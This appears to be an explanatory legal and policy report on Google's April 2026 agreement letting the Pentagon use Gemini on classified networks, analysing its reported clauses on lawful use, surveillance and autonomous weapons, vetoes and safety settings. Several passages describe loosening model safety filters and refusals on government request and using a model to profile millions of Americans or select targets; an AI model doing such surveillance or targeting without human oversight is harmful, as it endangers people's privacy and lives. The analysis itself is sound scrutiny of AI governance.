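# The terms of Google's April 2026 agreement for classified Pentagon use of Gemini

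## What did Google and the Pentagon agree, and how is the wording known?

On 27 April 2026 Google amended an existing contract with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. The amendment lets the military use Gemini, Google's family of large language models, for classified work. Neither side has published it. Outsiders know of four provisions, which first appeared in *Google Signs Classified AI Deal With Pentagon Amid Employee Opposition*, a report of 28 April by the technology news site The Information. One sets out the permitted uses, one deals with surveillance and weapons, one denies Google a veto, and one obliges the company to help adjust the models' safety settings. Much of the argument since then has been about single words in those provisions, such as "should" and "appropriate", so it matters how reliably the wording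 is known.

### The contract that Google amended

The underlying award dates from July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys and spreads AI across the department, announced contracts with the American developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government may spend under it, according to CDAO (2025). The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to Google at the time of award, about one percent of the ceiling, according to the award notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*. For that, Google was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and "enterprise" use, meaning administrative work. Google's own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), listed products the Pentagon "may deploy", including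 Google's AI chips, its software for building AI agents and its cloud data centres.

The contract, number HQ0883-25-9-0013, is an other transaction agreement, a flexible kind of federal contract that is often used for prototypes and is exempt from most standard procurement rules. Ordinary defence contracts include many standard clauses on matters such as accounting, subcontracting and disputes, but in an other transaction the two sides negotiate most of these matters themselves. HigherGov's entry lists Google's agreement as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards and as needing no subcontracting plan. This suits technology companies that do not want to reorganise their bookkeeping for one customer. It also makes the April amendment harder to reconstruct from press reports, because a reader cannot assume that standard clauses fill the gaps.

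Published records give different end dates for the agreement. The award notice gives an estimated completion date of July 2026, while HigherGov lists the same agreement as running from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. The later date is probably right. Bowden's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (2025) describes all four awards as two-year contracts, and The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives two years for OpenAI's parallel agreement. The July 2026 date may refer only to the work that the first $2 million paid for, though there is no explanation in the notice or the database. It would also have been odd to negotiate classified use of Gemini with less than three months left on the agreement, unless the amendment extended it. It is not known whether it did, and HigherGov last updated its entry in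 August 2025, too early to show any extension.

It is unclear which agreement Google amended. A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the unit that sells to governments, told The Information only that the new deal amended the company's "existing contract". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the spokesperson dated that contract to November, which matches neither the July award nor any other announcement. The July award is still the most likely candidate, because The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on the contract papers, traces the classified-network deals of 2026 to the July 2025 prototype agreements. The Pentagon had already revised those agreements more than once before the 2026 deals. A revision in November 2025 would explain the spokesperson's date, but that is a guess.

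### From the unclassified portal to classified networks

The Pentagon was already using Gemini before the April agreement. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, an internal portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's government version of Gemini was the first model on the portal (Google Cloud, 2025). It was almost the only model there until 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added products from OpenAI and xAI, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

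GenAI.mil handles only unclassified material. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level", and the portal's models are cleared for Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Classified networks are government computer networks that are separate from the public internet and approved for secret information. Staff use them for a wide range of sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to the Reuters report *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (Shah, 2026). The April amendment therefore changed the kind of work the military could do with Gemini, which it already used every day.

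Google seems to have had the infrastructure for classified work well before the agreement. Kelly noted in July 2025 that Google Distributed Cloud, a version of the company's cloud that can run "air-gapped" (with no connection to outside networks), had just gained Level 6 authorisation for classified data, on top of an earlier Top Secret clearance. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026) that the deal included an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests to a model and receive its answers without a chat window.

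### The four reported clauses

Shah relayed the provisions from The Information's report as follows.

- Permitted uses: the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The surveillance and weapons sentence: both sides accept that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for," certain things, namely "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including target selection)", with the closing qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control".
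- The no-veto clause: the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" what the text terms "lawful Government operational decision-making".
- The safety-settings clause: Google must help to adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks.

An autonomous weapon, as mentioned in the second item, can select and attack targets after activation without further action by a human operator. The safety settings and filters in the fourth item are controls that lead a model to decline some requests or that block its answers.

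The first three items include quoted words, but Shah paraphrased the fourth, as did the outlets that repeated it. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, Google "agreed to adjust" its settings, while according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the company has to help modify them. Without the contract's exact wording, outsiders can't tell whether Google must make the changes itself or help someone else make them, or whether that duty has limits.

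Even the quoted passages are fragments. The reports do not show how the contract defines "AI System" or "appropriate", or whether the no-veto clause directly follows the sentence it seems to qualify. Still, the fragments appear to be copied from a written text. Reuters capitalized "AI System", "Agreement" and "Government", as lawyers do with defined terms, and a source speaking from memory would be unlikely to reproduce the capitals.

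### How strong the evidence is

All four clauses trace back to one unnamed person. Shah described The Information's source as someone familiar with the matter, and added that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither Alphabet, Google's parent company, nor the Pentagon had immediately responded. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* described the source as someone inside Google and noted that, according to The Information, the contract's full details are classified. Dozens of later articles quote the same phrases, but articles that share a source don't corroborate each other. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, for example, quotes the surveillance and weapons sentence and the no-veto clause in the same words and cites no document of its own.

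On 28 April a Pentagon official confirmed to Bloomberg that the deal existed, and a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, discussed the deal on the record and, according to Tom's Hardware, said the department wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier.

Google and the Pentagon appear to have signed the agreement on Monday 27 April, although many accounts date it to Tuesday 28 April, when the news broke. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the parties signed at 4 p.m. on Monday, and Transformer also reports that Google signed that day. The same day, several hundred Google employees sent the company's chief executive a letter opposing classified work.

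The clause granting permitted uses is the best supported. A separate source confirmed to Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use". People with knowledge of the deal gave the phrase as "any lawful governmental purpose" in the report summarised by GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office confirmed that the agreement contains the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). These people agree that lawfulness is the test, but differ over whether the contract reads "government" or "governmental" and "purpose" or "use", probably because they were describing a text they could not hand over. None of the variants obviously narrows the grant, but these accounts are weak support for any argument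 that depends on the exact wording.

Two pieces of evidence indirectly support the surveillance and weapons sentence. Before the signing, Erin Woo reported in The Information, citing a person with direct knowledge of the talks, that Google had proposed contract language to keep its AI out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons and their targeting, unless people had "appropriate" oversight and control. This is so similar to the sentence later reported as final that the final version was probably based on it. After the signing, Google gave the press a statement, which the Washington Examiner quoted at length, saying it stood by a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The wording is similar to the reported sentence but omits "and control" and the mention of target selection. The statement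 describes this as a view shared across the public and private sectors, and the spokesperson did not tell the paper that the contract contains it.

There is less evidence for the no-veto clause. The Washington Examiner quoted part of it without naming a source, though the clause is consistent with the Pentagon's refusal, noted in the same article, to let private companies have the final say over how it uses their programs. The safety-settings clause has the weakest support of the four, since the only evidence for it is a paraphrase from a single source. Google's statement did not dispute either clause. It described the arrangement as access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", which neither confirms nor rules out a duty to change the filters.

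The Pentagon publicly confirmed the agreement on 1 May, when the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection, a newer AI company. Some press accounts count seven companies because the department left Oracle out of the first version of the release and added it hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the release, the deals put the companies' AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". The release is the closest thing to an official description of the permitted uses, though it comes from only one of the two parties. It covers all eight companies in one phrase and quotes no contract, so it cannot settle the wording of Google's. It does not mention surveillance, autonomous weapons, vetoes or filters.

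### What the records lawsuit released

The first contract papers became public in September 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept, an investigative news site. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology assisted with the suit. The papers run to over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and cover the July 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with later amendments.

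The papers show that Google agreed to work with the Pentagon as well as supply software. Under an information-sharing provision that appears in all four agreements, Google agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", brief officials on how its models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, it could receive test datasets built around military tasks and briefings on operational missions and threats. Some provisions name Google, which was to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified settings, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and to lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based simulations of real-world scenarios, and to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models.

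All four contracts contain a passage relevant to the later dispute over weapons. It describes future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". So autonomous systems were within the scope of Google's Pentagon work nine months before the April amendment, though the term could cover an unarmed supply drone as well as a weapon, and the passage does not show that Google worked on either. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

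The release did not include Google's terms for classified networks. Its only classified-network contract was OpenAI's, dated 27 February 2026, and The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent papers from the other companies. The same article reports that OpenAI's February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", redacted in full, and that no released document about Google or xAI has one. If Google's April amendment was not among the released pages, the lack of such a section in those pages does not show whether the amendment provides for oversight.

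The released documents may not all be final versions. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and no page was marked as a draft. But according to The Intercept, when reporters asked about an OpenAI document with a contentious clause on model refusals, a government lawyer confirmed that it was the executed version. The lawyer told them hours later to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon and OpenAI both maintain that it was a draft. Nobody has raised a similar doubt about Google's documents, but they were released through the same process.

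No further release of Google's terms was known as of early December 2026. Any future release might be partial, like that of OpenAI's contract for classified networks. The government handed over that contract but blacked out whole sections, including the one on oversight.

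## What does "any lawful government purpose" allow?

The phrase lets the Pentagon use Gemini for anything the government may legally do, unless another part of the agreement prohibits it. It reflects a policy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026, three and a half months before Google signed.

### Where the phrase comes from

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memo dated 9 January. Most of the memo is about adopting AI quickly, but two sentences on the fifth page deal with suppliers' restrictions. Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

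The order about contracts governs the restrictions a supplier may write into them. The sentence about models could reach further, because a model trained to decline certain requests also limits what the military can do with it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, reads the sentence as covering both suppliers' contract terms and the guardrails they build into their models (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

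It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the July deadline. A law firm's undated note on LexBlog described the contract language as "not yet publicly released", and no standard clause has become public since. In October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI, but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes its aim as supporting President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Hegseth's memo demanded model objectivity separately from the lawful-use clause, so the October guidance is not evidence that the clause exists.

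The missing clause may not matter much for the leading AI companies. The Pentagon had announced its classified-network deals two months before the deadline, and a standard clause for ordinary procurement contracts would not have applied automatically to an "other transaction" agreement like Google's.

The wording that Google and the Pentagon reportedly chose is closer to a General Services Administration (GSA) draft than to Hegseth's text. The GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, released the draft contract clause for AI on 6 March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms and barred the AI system from refusing a task based on the supplier's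 "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An agency and a supplier could still have agreed to revise the licence for a particular order.

Google signed seven weeks after that draft appeared. Lawyers on either side may have borrowed from it, though nobody has reported that they did. The phrase also predates AI contracts. Federal rules on sensitive unclassified information use "lawful government purpose" to mean any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal authority. If Google's agreement uses the phrase in that sense, what it allows depends partly on the government's own view of its powers.

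GSA later dropped the broad licence after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls "substantial pushback from industry". The 17 June redraft, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), limited the government to "the specific purposes and scope of work defined within the contract" or order, and to the model's commercially available features. Venable's list of rights under the new licence does not include the ban on refusals.

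GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) goes through the changes since June and does not mention the licence, so the narrower grant probably survived. The clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Even so, a civilian agency that buys a chatbot through GSA probably gets a narrower permission than the Pentagon got from Google.

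### How the phrase works as a grant

AI companies usually sell access under an acceptable-use policy, which lists uses they prohibit. Some of these uses are crimes, but others are legal. For instance, a policy might forbid tracking people without their consent, which a government investigator can often do legally. Customers have to follow both the law and the policy.

A grant for "any lawful government purpose" removes the policy as a separate limit. Tillipman similarly describes Hegseth's order as effectively requiring suppliers to drop any restriction that the law does not impose. Defense One (2026), a military news site, similarly concludes that using force with AI need only meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to any use of force.

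The word "lawful" adds no new limit on the government, because the Constitution and federal statutes bind the Pentagon whatever a contract says. A government official or lawyer will nearly always be the one to judge whether a given use is legal, before the work starts. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A supplier that disagrees can usually object only after the fact.

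The word "purpose" could make the grant slightly wider than "use" would. An agency may pursue a lawful purpose, such as catching spies, by a method of doubtful legality. Under "any lawful purpose", arguably only the aim has to be lawful, whereas "any lawful use" would apply to the method itself. An illegal method stays illegal under either wording, so the difference would matter only if Google claimed that a doubtful method breached the agreement. Reports disagree on which word the agreement uses, so little can be concluded from this distinction.

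The laws that determine what is "lawful" can also change during a contract. When OpenAI made a Pentagon deal in February 2026, its officials said that "lawful" meant lawful on the day of signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, calls this reading highly non-standard. No report suggests that Google's agreement limits "lawful" to the law as of April 2026. If Congress or the president loosened or tightened a surveillance rule, the permitted uses of Gemini would presumably expand or shrink accordingly, without new consent from Google.

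### An example: profiles built from bought records

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to find foreign agents inside the United States. It buys records on several million Americans from data brokers, which are companies that collect and resell personal information. The records include purchases, web browsing and phone locations. The agency has Gemini read the records and write a profile of each person. Astral Codex Ten gives a harsher version, in which a model gives every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Under the law in early 2026, some parts of the agency's project would be legal, some would be open to dispute, and no specific rule would cover others.

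Buying most of the records is legal. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. But the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose this protection for information they give a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 requires a special court's approval for much intelligence surveillance inside the country, but it mainly covers wiretaps, searches and compelled disclosure, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary purchase from a broker.

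Executive Order 12333, which the president issued in 1981, allows intelligence agencies to collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Pentagon's procedures treat information as publicly available if the public can buy it. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

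The law is less clear on bought phone locations. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company, even though the company already has them. The reasoning seems to fit bought data too, since a location history reveals the same things however the government gets it. But the police in *Carpenter* had used a court order to compel the phone company to hand over the data, rather than buying it. The Court also called its decision narrow and said it was not considering collection for national security.

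The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. By early 2026 the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether the government needs a warrant to buy such data. Astral Codex Ten lists certain phone-location data as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to use what it buys. A court might agree, but a Pentagon lawyer could approve buying that data today based on the agency's reading.

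Next, Gemini combines the records, which is the step that makes the project intrusive. There is very little law on this step. Fourth Amendment cases mostly depend on how the government obtained information, and analysing data that an agency already holds legally does not normally count as another search. Some judges have started to consider what separate pieces of data reveal together. The majority in *Carpenter* stressed that location points add up to a record of someone's family, political and religious ties, and in 2021 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against an aerial surveillance programme in Baltimore. Neither ruling dealt with bought records, and FISA has no rule on analysing them.

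Astral Codex Ten overstates the case when it concludes that the government can do "whatever they want" with such data, apart from the exception for phone locations. The procedures for Executive Order 12333 require an intelligence agency to have an authorised purpose for holding information on Americans, and they limit how long it may keep the information and with whom it may share it. The president can rewrite that order, but only Congress can change the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned allows it or the records belong to an authorised law-enforcement activity. A loyalty score based on political posts would probably break that rule, but a profile based on travel and spending might not.

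The law is much clearer if the agency wants to add intercepted communications. In Astral Codex Ten's rough summary, agencies may not deliberately gather Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep what they pick up "incidentally" while looking for foreigners, for example by tapping an undersea cable. They may then search that material only in a targeted way, such as by looking up one person they suspect of spying. Using Gemini to profile everyone in the material would break this rule, though using it to profile everyone in a data broker's database would probably be legal.

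Under a grant for any lawful government purpose, the Pentagon could have Gemini build profiles from most of the bought records. It could include the phone locations if its lawyers kept to the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of *Carpenter*. A supplier's policy against mass profiling would have ruled out the whole project without anyone having to settle the legal questions. The surveillance and weapons sentence in Google's agreement is also relevant, but how much it limits the project depends on whether it binds the Pentagon.

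### Should the law be the only limit?

The Pentagon argues for the standard partly on the grounds that the rules should come from an elected president and Congress, with courts applying the law, rather than from an unelected AI company that can change its policy whenever it likes. If every supplier kept its own restrictions, the military's rules for the same mission would also vary depending on whose model it used. When Anthropic refused the phrase in early 2026, the Pentagon replied that it would not carry out the surveillance and autonomous-weapons activities that worried the company. According to the trade news site GovConWire, it added that it follows all legal requirements, so the company should permit every lawful use.

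There is also a practical argument. Commanders cannot stop to negotiate each new use with a supplier, and they do not want to rely on a tool that the supplier might switch off during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because it wanted to remove the risk of a shutoff. Those terms tie the limits to existing law and leave the government to interpret it.

The argument that the law, rather than a company, should set the limits is strong where Congress has made a choice. If a statute allows a certain kind of wiretap with a judge's approval, it is hard to see why a company's policy staff should overrule it. The argument is weaker for profiling based on purchased records. Congress has neither approved nor banned it, so in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide whether it is allowed.

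The practical argument is also weaker than it first seems. A supplier can negotiate an exclusion for mass profiling when it signs, without having to approve each later use. GSA dropped the broad licence and kept buying AI. Admittedly, military operations are less predictable than an order for office software, and a vague exclusion could delay a legal mission while lawyers argued over how many people must be monitored for surveillance to count as "mass".

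Critics of the "any lawful government purpose" standard reply that surveillance laws such as FISA and Executive Order 12333 date from a time when people had to do most of the reading. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the labor required was once the strongest protection against mass analysis, because no agency could read every text message from a month to find the ones about a particular dissident. A keyword search took less work, but it missed anyone who avoided the keyword. A language model can read all the messages and follow indirect references. This objection is most persuasive for bought records, where the difficulty of analysis provided much of the protection that the law did not. It is less persuasive for intercepted communications, where the rule on targeted searches already forbids the worst case. Governments were also mining data automatically long before language models existed,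 so AI has greatly extended an old practice.

The other main objection is that officials can secretly widen what counts as lawful. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that the president could order the mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, according to Astral Codex Ten. The government later moved the programme, still secret, under FISA and its supervising court. In May 2015, two years after a leak revealed the collection of phone records, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Congress ended the bulk collection the following month with the USA FREEDOM Act.

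The executive branch therefore treated the programme as lawful for well over a decade, but a court found it illegal once the court could examine it openly. During those years, a supplier with Google's terms would have had little basis for objecting, because it would have had to dispute a legal opinion it was not allowed to read.

That history supports the critics, but a ban in the supplier's contract might not have stopped the programme. Government lawyers would also have interpreted the ban, and they can read such terms narrowly. Astral Codex Ten reports that officials use "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching their databases in bulk, not filling them. A ban would have helped only if the supplier could see what the government was doing and could enforce its own interpretation.

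Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts, rather than suppliers, should answer questions about surveillance and lethal force, because contracts bind only the companies that sign them and the parties can amend them in private. A lawful-use standard would be much easier to defend if Congress had first decided how the government may use a model to analyze millions of records it has bought.

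## What does the sentence on surveillance and autonomous weapons forbid?

The sentence on surveillance and autonomous weapons probably forbids nothing outright. Google and the Pentagon use it to state a shared view about these two uses of Gemini. They write "should" rather than "shall", and they make an exception for at least one of the uses, perhaps both, when people supervise the AI appropriately. The sentence could still help Google in a dispute over what the agreement means. It might also cover software that picks targets, which the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons mostly does not cover.

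### A shared statement of purpose

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) quotes the opening words from The Information's report: "the parties agree that the AI System is not intended for". Because both parties agree, the Pentagon can't dismiss the sentence as Google's private policy. But they agree on a description of the AI, and neither of them clearly promises to do or avoid anything. A plain prohibition would name the party that has to refrain, for example "the Government shall not use the AI System for" these purposes. The reported wording names nobody.

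The phrase "not intended for" could protect Google in the way a product label protects a manufacturer. A ladder maker might warn that a ladder is not intended for use as a scaffold, mainly so that a buyer who uses it that way bears the risk. Similarly, if Gemini misidentified a target, Google could reply that it never offered the model for that job. Nobody has reported whether Google wanted the phrase for this reason.

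Federal purchasing staff learn to treat words of intention as non-binding. The Department of Commerce's *Use of Permissive Language* (2023), which covers soliciting and evaluating bids, recommends phrases such as "The Government intends to" over "shall", "must" or "will", since there is "no reason for the Government to attempt to handcuff itself". A finished agreement is a different kind of document, but a government lawyer drafting one is likely to understand "intended" the same way.

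The Supreme Court took a related view in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a case about a law that reserves some government contracts for veteran-owned businesses. The law opened by stating its purpose, to meet annual contracting goals, and the Court held that this did not change the plain meaning of the command that followed. By the same logic, a statement of what Gemini is intended for would not narrow a clear permission to use it for "any lawful government purpose". The comparison is loose because *Kingdomware* concerned a statute, and because it is not known whether Google's sentence is in a preamble or among the operative terms.

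### "Should not" and "shall not"

The best-known criticism of the sentence is about its verb. Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued on X that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not" and "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", Transformer reported. If Bullock is right, the Pentagon could use Gemini for either purpose without breaching the agreement, and Google would have no grounds to sue. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote more bluntly of "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin".

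Federal drafting conventions mostly support Bullock. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Definitions*, "shall" indicates a command and "may" indicates permission, while "should" means an expected course of action that officials follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. Officials can therefore decide that the circumstances justify a different course.

Some rulings have given "should" even less force. Under one purchasing rule, agencies "should" ask three contractors for quotations on larger orders. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government, read the word as "a request or suggestion", according to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001). The Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contract awards, reached a similar result in a case about a contract that used "shall" for smaller orders but said officials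 "should" check whether to reserve orders above a certain value for small businesses. The office held that officials could skip the check on those larger orders, as SmallGovCon's *Small Business Set-Asides Not Required Under NETCENTS-2, Says GAO* explains.

A later ruling gives "should" more weight. Judge Solomson of the Court of Federal Claims considered a defence purchasing rule under which officials "should" hold discussions with bidders, and called "should" "a term synonymous with neither 'may' nor 'shall.'" Law360's *How Claims Court Ruling May Alter High Dollar Procurements* says the rule created an expectation, so the court had to decide whether the Pentagon had documented an adequate reason for departing from it. If a court read Google's sentence this way, the Pentagon could use Gemini for mass surveillance only if it had a reason.

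That would be a modest and unlikely win for Google. Judge Solomson was applying a published regulation governing how officials run a competition, and a losing bidder can ask the court to review whether they followed it, whereas Google would be arguing over a private agreement about secret work. Other transaction agreements are also outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so its definition of "should" does not automatically apply. A court would look at the word's ordinary meaning and the rest of the agreement. If the agreement uses "shall" for Google's own duties, the contrast would hurt Google, as it hurt the small businesses in the contract dispute. The reports do not include the verb in the safety-settings clause.

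There is a reasonable argument that the sentence has some legal force. Judges try to give every part of a contract some effect. Contract law also doesn't require any particular word for a promise, so "the parties agree" might make the sentence more binding than "should" alone would. If the Pentagon asked Google's engineers to tune Gemini to pick targets with no human review, Google could argue that both sides had agreed the AI was not meant for this, and that the agreement therefore did not oblige it to do the work. The sentence seems more useful for resisting such a request than for stopping the Pentagon from acting on its own.

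The sentence also has a political use. An official who approved mass surveillance with Gemini might have to explain to an inspector general or a congressional committee why the department did something it had agreed "should not" happen. Cautious officials can use that prospect to argue against such a project within the department. Pressure from outside depends on someone finding out, which is difficult when the work is classified.

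Bullock is therefore probably right that Google could not win a court order or damages on this sentence alone. But the agreement is known only in fragments, so no one can be sure that there is "no enforceable obligation."

### Two uses without definitions

No report gives a definition of "domestic mass surveillance" or "autonomous weapons" from the agreement, and the Pentagon could comply with the sentence by reading either term narrowly.

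"Domestic" might refer to people in the United States or to Americans anywhere. On either reading, the sentence does not cover mass surveillance of foreigners abroad. "Mass" has no numerical threshold, so ten thousand separate searches, each with its own justification, might count as mass surveillance or as ten thousand targeted searches. "Surveillance" could mean collecting information, analysing it, or both. If it means only collecting, the sentence would not cover having Gemini write profiles from records an agency has already bought.

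The government might also take the term to cover only illegal surveillance. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The order does not prohibit lawful mass surveillance. If the Pentagon read Google's sentence the same way, the sentence would add nothing to the requirement that every use be lawful.

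The Pentagon has an official definition of "autonomous weapons", but the agreement may not adopt it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people in the debate conflate several terms, and that the military fields some weapons capable of acting autonomously as "semi-autonomous" only because of policy. A change in policy could therefore change whether Google's sentence covers such a weapon, even if the weapon's software stayed the same.

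The parenthesis "(including target selection)" may be the most important part of the sentence. Choosing targets is already part of what makes a weapon autonomous, so the words could just explain the term and apply only to weapons that find and attack their own targets. But a lawyer for Google could reply that the drafters would not have added words that change nothing, so the sentence must also cover software that chooses targets for a separate weapon, such as a program that sends coordinates to an aircraft crew. Gemini is much more likely to do that kind of work than to steer a missile.

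### The exception for human oversight

The sentence ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control", but it is unclear whether this phrase qualifies only autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance as well. If it qualifies only autonomous weapons, the two sides agreed that nobody should use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance at all. If it qualifies both, the sentence would not rule out the Pentagon using Gemini to profile millions of Americans, provided that officials oversaw the work appropriately.

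Ordinary English allows both readings. If a sign reads "Not to be used for diving or lane swimming without a lifeguard", most people would take "without a lifeguard" to apply to both activities. But "control" suits a weapon better than a surveillance programme, and the parenthesis about target selection links the end of the sentence to weapons.

Courts have no fixed rule for deciding whether a closing phrase applies to a whole list or only to its last item. The Supreme Court applied one only to the last item in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), but to the whole list in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), partly because a comma came before the phrase. The published versions of Google's sentence have no comma before "without", which slightly favours applying the phrase only to weapons. This is weak evidence, especially because outsiders can't check the punctuation. The Pentagon's lawyers would presumably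 prefer the reading that permits more.

Google's press statement after the signing, which eWeek attributes to spokesperson Jenn Crider, has the same ambiguity as the contract because it puts the two uses and the exception in the same order. It also omits the parenthesis about target selection, which makes it a little easier to read the exception as covering both uses. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had been much clearer in February. Transformer quotes a post in which he wrote that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and made no exception for supervised programmes.

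Crider's statement also omits "and control", so it describes a weaker condition than the one reported from the contract. Oversight can mean reviewing decisions after the fact, whereas control suggests that a person can step in and change the outcome. The difference may be small in practice, because the White House's June memorandum defines "controllability" loosely, as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person could have that ability without approving each decision in advance.

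Whichever reading is correct, the sentence does not rule out autonomous weapons that are under "appropriate" human oversight and control. The Pentagon has used the word "appropriate" in its own weapons policy since 2012.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

That policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself toward a tank an operator chose is semi-autonomous.

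Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which quotes that paper, adds that human judgment does not require manual control and can consist of a broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. US policy therefore permits a weapon that picks its own targets if people exercise enough judgment before launching it.

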